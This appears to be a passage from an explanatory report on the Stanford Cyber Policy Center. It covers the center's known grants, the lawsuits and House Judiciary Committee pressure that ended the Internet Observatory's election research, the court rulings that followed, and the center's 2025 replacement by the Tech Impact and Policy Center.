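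The list was also incomplete because it omitted the Knight Foundation, which had helped to start the Program on Democracy and the Internet and gave it another $2 million in July 2019. Gill (2019) announced the grant in *Strengthening democracy in the digital age* as part of nearly $50 million for research on technology and democracy. Five other universities received $5 million each to create new research centers.

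### Grants of known size

The funders and Stanford have published amounts for six grants made after the center opened:

| Date | Funder | Purpose | Amount for Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Craig Newmark Philanthropies | The Observatory | $5,000,000 |
| July 2019 | Knight Foundation | Program on Democracy and the Internet | $2,000,000 |
| October 2020 | Hewlett Foundation | The center's communications | $53,000 |
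| 2021 | National Science Foundation | Research on misinformation | $748,437 |
| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | The Observatory | $350,000 |
| July 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | The center's general work | $100,000 |

These total about $8.25 million, of which the Observatory received almost three quarters. Only $153,000 was for the center as a whole. The true proportions may have been quite different, since many grants are missing and Stanford may have paid some of the central costs itself. Still, the pattern fits the center's structure, which let donors choose a program whose subject interested them.

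Newmark's gift was for recruiting nearly a dozen people with experience in the technology industry. Newmark and the Knight Foundation also supported the Election Integrity Partnership in 2020. The Hewlett Foundation's 2020 grant paid for a redesigned website and a series of policy briefings. Its general grant in 2022 supplemented the original $15 million.

The NSF award was $3 million, but Stanford received about a quarter of it, spread over five years. The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public led the project. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The National Science Foundation Awards 3M to Collaborative UW and Stanford Team*, DiResta and Hancock were to develop models of how people start and spread disinformation. The Observatory applied for the grant only after the 2020 election. The Stanford Internet Observatory (2023) stated in a fact sheet, which became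 part of a congressional hearing record, that neither this grant nor any other government money had paid for its study of that election.

### Grants of unknown size

The Charles Koch Foundation gave Keller a grant in September 2020 to hire a research fellow and graduate students, do research and educate the public about content moderation. The foundation did not publish the amount. It also supported the Observatory, as did the Omidyar Network and Felicis Ventures. The Ford Foundation gave DigiChina enough to run for two years, and Webster hoped to raise more for additional staff. A Harvard and MIT initiative on the ethics of AI had supported DigiChina earlier.

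Frank McCourt, a businessman who wanted to change how social media works, was another donor. In June 2023 Stanford became a founding partner of an institute run by McCourt's nonprofit, Project Liberty, alongside Georgetown University and Sciences Po. Stanford Report wrote that the university would receive "philanthropic support" and presented the center's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies as one of three parts of the partnership, with the others at Stanford's ethics center and HAI. McCourt's organization therefore counts as a funder of work at the center, but neither Stanford nor Project Liberty (2023) disclosed the total or the center's share.

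No full budget for the center appears to be public, so it is impossible to determine how much it spent each year or how much of that came from Stanford. The Stanford Internet Observatory disclosed that it relied heavily on its early donors. After Stamos stepped down as director, it wrote that its founding grants would soon run out and that it was still looking for new support.

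## How and why was the center reorganised after 2024?

Stanford reorganized the center in two steps. In 2024, after a year of lawsuits and demands from Congress, the Observatory lost its leaders and stopped studying elections. In September 2025, the Tech Impact and Policy Center (TIP), led by Jeff Hancock, replaced the Cyber Policy Center. Stanford and outside observers disagree about what caused the first change, and Stanford seems to have given no public reason for the second.

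### The campaign against the Observatory

The critics objected to two projects that the Observatory ran with other research groups. The Election Integrity Partnership tracked misleading claims about voting in 2020, and the Virality Project did similar work on COVID-19 vaccines. According to a letter from the House Judiciary Committee (2023), people at the Observatory tracked both single posts and whole "narratives" by opening "tickets" in Jira, software that companies often use to handle customer requests. They shared their findings with the large social media companies.

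Critics saw this as indirect government censorship. The First Amendment restricts the government, but a university is generally free to tell a company what it thinks of a post, so the accusation depended on a link to federal officials. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired the committee, claimed to have found one. Public's *House Judiciary Chairman Jim Jordan Demands Stanford Turn Over Documents* quotes a letter in which he wrote that the Observatory had led an effort to "launder" requests from officials at the federal cybersecurity agency and the State Department who wanted to influence the 2020 election. Both agencies were then part of the Trump administration.

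The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the Observatory on April 12, 2023, after Stanford declined to hand over documents voluntarily. By June it was calling the response insufficient, according to its *Chairman Jordan Presses Stanford on Subpoena Compliance for Censorship Investigation* (2023). Its demands extended to students, including undergraduates, and it published their names, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. In November 2023 the committee's staff issued a report, which National Review summarized as finding that the election partnership had worked with officials and companies to violate conservatives' right to free speech.

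Meanwhile, the Observatory faced three lawsuits. The best known, *Hines v. Stamos*, came from America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller. It sued in Louisiana on May 2, 2023, on behalf of Jill Hines, co-director of Health Freedom Louisiana, and Jim Hoft, founder of the website The Gateway Pundit. The defendants included two think tanks, the Atlantic Council and the Aspen Institute. When America First Legal announced an early win in the case, it described the projects as a "mass-surveillance and censorship program".

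The researchers answered that the projects were academic work and that there was no evidence for the larger theory. Renée DiResta, who helped lead both projects and was a defendant, called the theory "circular sourcing", meaning that its supporters cited one another. But the critics were right that the partnership had recommended particular actions to the platforms, which it had publicly denied. Public quoted messages in which partnership members asked for posts to be labeled or removed. A federal appeals court later agreed that participants had "sometimes recommended actions", but said that in most cases the platforms took no detectable action.

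### The wind-down

Alex Stamos left as director in November 2023, reportedly citing the toll of the political pressure. DiResta left in June 2024, when Stanford did not renew her contract. Platformer reported that another employee's contract had expired that month and that others on the eight-person team had been told to look for other jobs. The Observatory would not study the 2024 election or any later one. Hancock, its faculty director, would take over what remained.

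Stanford "strongly disputed" that it was dismantling the Observatory. A spokesperson told Platformer that the Observatory's work would continue under new leadership, including its research on child safety, the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, the annual research conference and a consortium that produces teaching materials. A few days later the university also pointed to the Observatory's expiring founding grants.

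Platformer's and Stanford's accounts differ more in how they describe the changes than in the facts. Platformer had also reported that the child safety work, the journal and the conference would survive, and Stanford did not include elections in its list of continuing work. In its statement, Stanford complained of lawsuits and investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry", but did not concede that they had changed its plans.

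Jordan took credit, posting "Free speech wins again!" on June 14. He also told the Observatory's lawyer that he still expected it to comply with the subpoena, regardless of press reports about its closure.

### Money or politics?

The funding explanation is plausible because Craig Newmark's gift, the Observatory's largest known grant, was almost five years old, and Stamos had been its main fundraiser. Public later quoted a blogger's report that Frank McCourt, another donor to the center, had also stopped funding the Observatory. The blogger wrote that the Observatory still had other funding, but that some staff took McCourt's decision as a sign that Stanford had lost interest in their work.

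Dean Jackson (2024), in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, blamed the university. He interviewed researchers and funders across the field and found that foundations were still willing to pay for such research, but that support from universities was weak. Some universities had declined to raise money for it, and some academics had held back finished papers after their universities warned that they might not cover legal costs. Stanford had already spent millions of dollars defending its staff and students, and Jackson concluded that it no longer thought the Observatory worth saving in its existing form.

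This inference about Stanford came from interviews about the whole field, and DiResta sat on the board of the publication that printed it, though she had no part in the article. But a shortage of money does not easily explain why the Observatory gave up its election work in an election year while keeping its other work. Its main partner, the University of Washington, continued to study election misinformation in 2024. Kate Starbird, who worked on the subject there, had also faced threats and questioning by the committee. She told the committee that the attacks were having a chilling effect on researchers and that she was worried about her students.

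Both causes probably mattered. The expiring grants forced Stanford to decide what to do with the Observatory, and the legal bills and attacks made election research the easiest part to drop.

### What the courts decided

On June 26, 2024, less than two weeks after Platformer's report, the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a related case against federal officials. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court allows White House to request removal of misinformation* (2024) reported that the justices had thrown out an order restricting how officials could communicate with social media companies about moderation. Stanford was not a defendant, and the ruling was procedural, so it did not settle what a university may do. Hines was a plaintiff in both *Murthy* and *Hines v. Stamos*, the case against the Observatory. Judge Terry Doughty, who had issued the order in *Murthy*, was also hearing *Hines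 v. Stamos*.

Several of Doughty's early rulings favored the plaintiffs. In 2024 he refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Arbitration of Suit Alleging Stanford Internet Observatory et al. Collaborated* reported. He also denied motions to dismiss the case and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. But in July 2026 he dismissed the suit. Hines appealed without Hoft, and on November 24, 2026, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against her.

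DiResta (2026) quotes the appeals court's reasoning at length in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*. On September 8, 2020, the Democratic National Committee sent the partnership more than 200 webpages and posts, including a post in which Hines urged her followers to lobby for an end to the COVID-19 public health emergency. Hines argued that the partnership must have alerted Facebook, because Facebook acted against her page within a day. The judges found no communication between the partnership and Facebook about her. Facebook had not removed or restricted the post, and the partnership's records included a note that her COVID-19 posts were outside the scope of its work on elections.

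DiResta wrote that the censorship theory had lost in every court that examined the evidence. That describes the results fairly, but the rulings were narrower than it suggests. The appeals court held that Hines lacked standing because she could not trace her injury to Stanford or Stamos. It did not decide whether such a partnership could violate the First Amendment, and the dismissal was "without prejudice", so another suit is possible in principle.

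One of the other lawsuits was probably *Dressen v. Flaherty*, brought by people who said they had lost posts about COVID-19 vaccines because of pressure on social media companies. Goldman's *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)* reported that a magistrate judge had dismissed it, subject to review by a supervising judge.

The victories came two years after the Observatory's election research had ended, too late to affect it. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), which sided with the researchers, argued in its headline that the suit had already succeeded "at actual censorship".

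### From the Cyber Policy Center to TIP

The archive notice on the old center's website mentions "a broader scope" at TIP but gives no reason for the change. In 2025, the university was cutting $140 million from its budget and McFaul's ten years as director of FSI ended. Either could have been a reason to reorganize, but there is no direct evidence that either was.

The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center (TIP) studies how social media and AI affect people. Its stated mission is to turn research into practical benefits for "human agency and well-being" through partnerships, policies and tools that improve daily life. The Cyber Policy Center had been more concerned with democracy and security.

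| | Cyber Policy Center, late in its life | TIP |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Nathaniel Persily and Jeff Hancock, co-directors | Jeff Hancock, founding director |
| Leaders' fields | Law and communication | Communication |
| Programs | Democracy and the Internet; Social Media Lab; Platform Regulation; Governance of Emerging Technologies; Polarization and Social Change Lab | AI and Digital Literacy; Youth and Phones; AI and the Future of Social Science; Re-imagining Social Media |
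| Place in Stanford | Joint initiative of FSI and the law school | Part of FSI |

None of TIP's four programs has the same name as an old one. Most of the old programs had developed around their founders, whereas TIP's are named after topics. Two of the four have AI in their names, and none is about law, elections, cybersecurity or relations between countries, so the scope looks narrower in those areas, despite the notice.

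The new topics resemble work that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center publicized shortly before and after the change. This included a report on young people's safety and well-being online, a dissertation on short videos that teach older adults to recognize online deception, a dissertation on how social media distorts people's picture of society, and the work Hancock's Social Media Lab was doing for Australia. TIP therefore looks more like an expansion of Hancock's research than a new version of the collection of programs he had led with Persily.

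It is unclear whether the law school is still a partner. TIP describes itself only as part of FSI, but the old Stanford Cyber Policy Center website also named only FSI in its heading while the law school was a partner. The connection is looser now that TIP has no law professor as co-director.

### Where the programs went

TIP took over most of what was left of the Observatory. It publishes the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, hosts the research conference each September and helps run the teaching consortium. Hancock was the journal's founding editor, which probably made the transfer easier.

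Daphne Keller's work on platform regulation has returned to the law school, where it is now part of the Program in Law, Science and Technology. Her program had stayed active at the center until near the end of its time there. In 2025, Keller and a colleague, Joan Barata, appeared on a podcast to discuss the European Union's code of practice on disinformation, which was about to change from a voluntary agreement into part of a binding law.

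Three of the four programs the center opened with in 2019 had disappeared from its website's main list before TIP replaced the center: the Observatory, the Global Digital Policy Incubator, and the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, which had run DigiChina. They had not necessarily closed. In its final year, for instance, the center still reported an appearance by the Incubator's Charles Mok on a Taiwanese television program.

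The fourth, Persily's Program on Democracy and the Internet, stayed on the list to the end, as did the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies and Robb Willer's Polarization and Social Change Lab. None of them is among TIP's programs. However, their leaders' professorships did not depend on the center, so the research could continue elsewhere at Stanford.

### The dinner with foreign regulators

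In the same month that TIP replaced the center, the center faced a new accusation. On September 24, 2025, the center and the Social Media Lab hosted a private dinner where academics met officials from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's online safety regulator, gave the keynote speech. *Stanford’s Cyber Policy Center Coordinates International Internet Censorship*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, reported 21 guests and based its account on a leaked agenda.

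The agenda was titled "Compliance and Enforcement in a Rapidly Evolving Landscape". Its stated purpose, which Jordan later quoted, was to discuss how governments were enforcing "existing regulations related to online trust and safety". It also included a call for stronger networks between regulators and academics. The Stanford Review took this as a plan for a "coordinated censorship framework", and Public's *Obama-Linked Stanford Center Held Secret Meeting With Foreign Governments* called it a plot to censor the internet globally. Public also alleged that McCourt's Project Liberty Institute had paid for the event.

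The quoted parts of the agenda show that the organizers wanted regulators and researchers to cooperate, but not that anyone at the dinner agreed to remove Americans' posts. The worry that foreign rules could reach into the United States had some basis, because Inman Grant had tried in 2024 to make X remove material worldwide, arguing that Australians could get around a local block. The published accounts of the dinner come from its critics and from Jordan's committee, and without one from the organizers it is hard to know what the guests discussed.

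The relationship with Australia, at least, was public. Inman Grant's office announced on September 25 that a Stanford-led group of academics would help evaluate the country's age limit for social media.

### Jordan's letter and what followed

On October 22, 2025, Jordan wrote to Hancock demanding documents, emails and text messages about the dinner and the center's work with foreign governments. He told Hancock to preserve all relevant records and respond by November 5. Jordan linked the dinner to the Observatory's election work and accused Stanford's lawyer of misleading the committee and threatening its staff during the earlier investigation. The letter came after TIP had replaced the center, so it cannot have caused the change.

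It is unclear whether Stanford replied. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* page, which runs to July 2026, lists no later letter or subpoena to the university. This is only weak evidence that the matter ended there, because the page also omits the October letter.

Jordan did pursue the keynote speaker, eSafety Commissioner Inman Grant. Her office's *Log 194 Document Set* (2026) includes two of his letters. In the first, dated November 18, he called her a "noted zealot for global takedowns" and asked her to give the committee an interview. She declined on December 2. Jordan tried again on December 30, noting that she was an American citizen and had been willing to travel to Stanford, and warned that the committee might take further steps. SBS's *eSafety commissioner hits back at US politician's 'zealot for global takedowns' claim* reported that she publicly rejected the "zealot" label,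 and Biometric Update's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner stands firm in face of US demands* reported that she was still resisting the demand in early 2026.

Republicans lost their House majority in the midterm elections of November 2026, and with it Jordan's chairmanship. Jahangir and Jackson (2026), in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?*, reported that the job would go to Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat who had opposed Jordan's investigations of European regulation. House Republicans chose Jordan as their leader for the new Congress, but he will no longer be able to issue subpoenas because his party will be in the minority.
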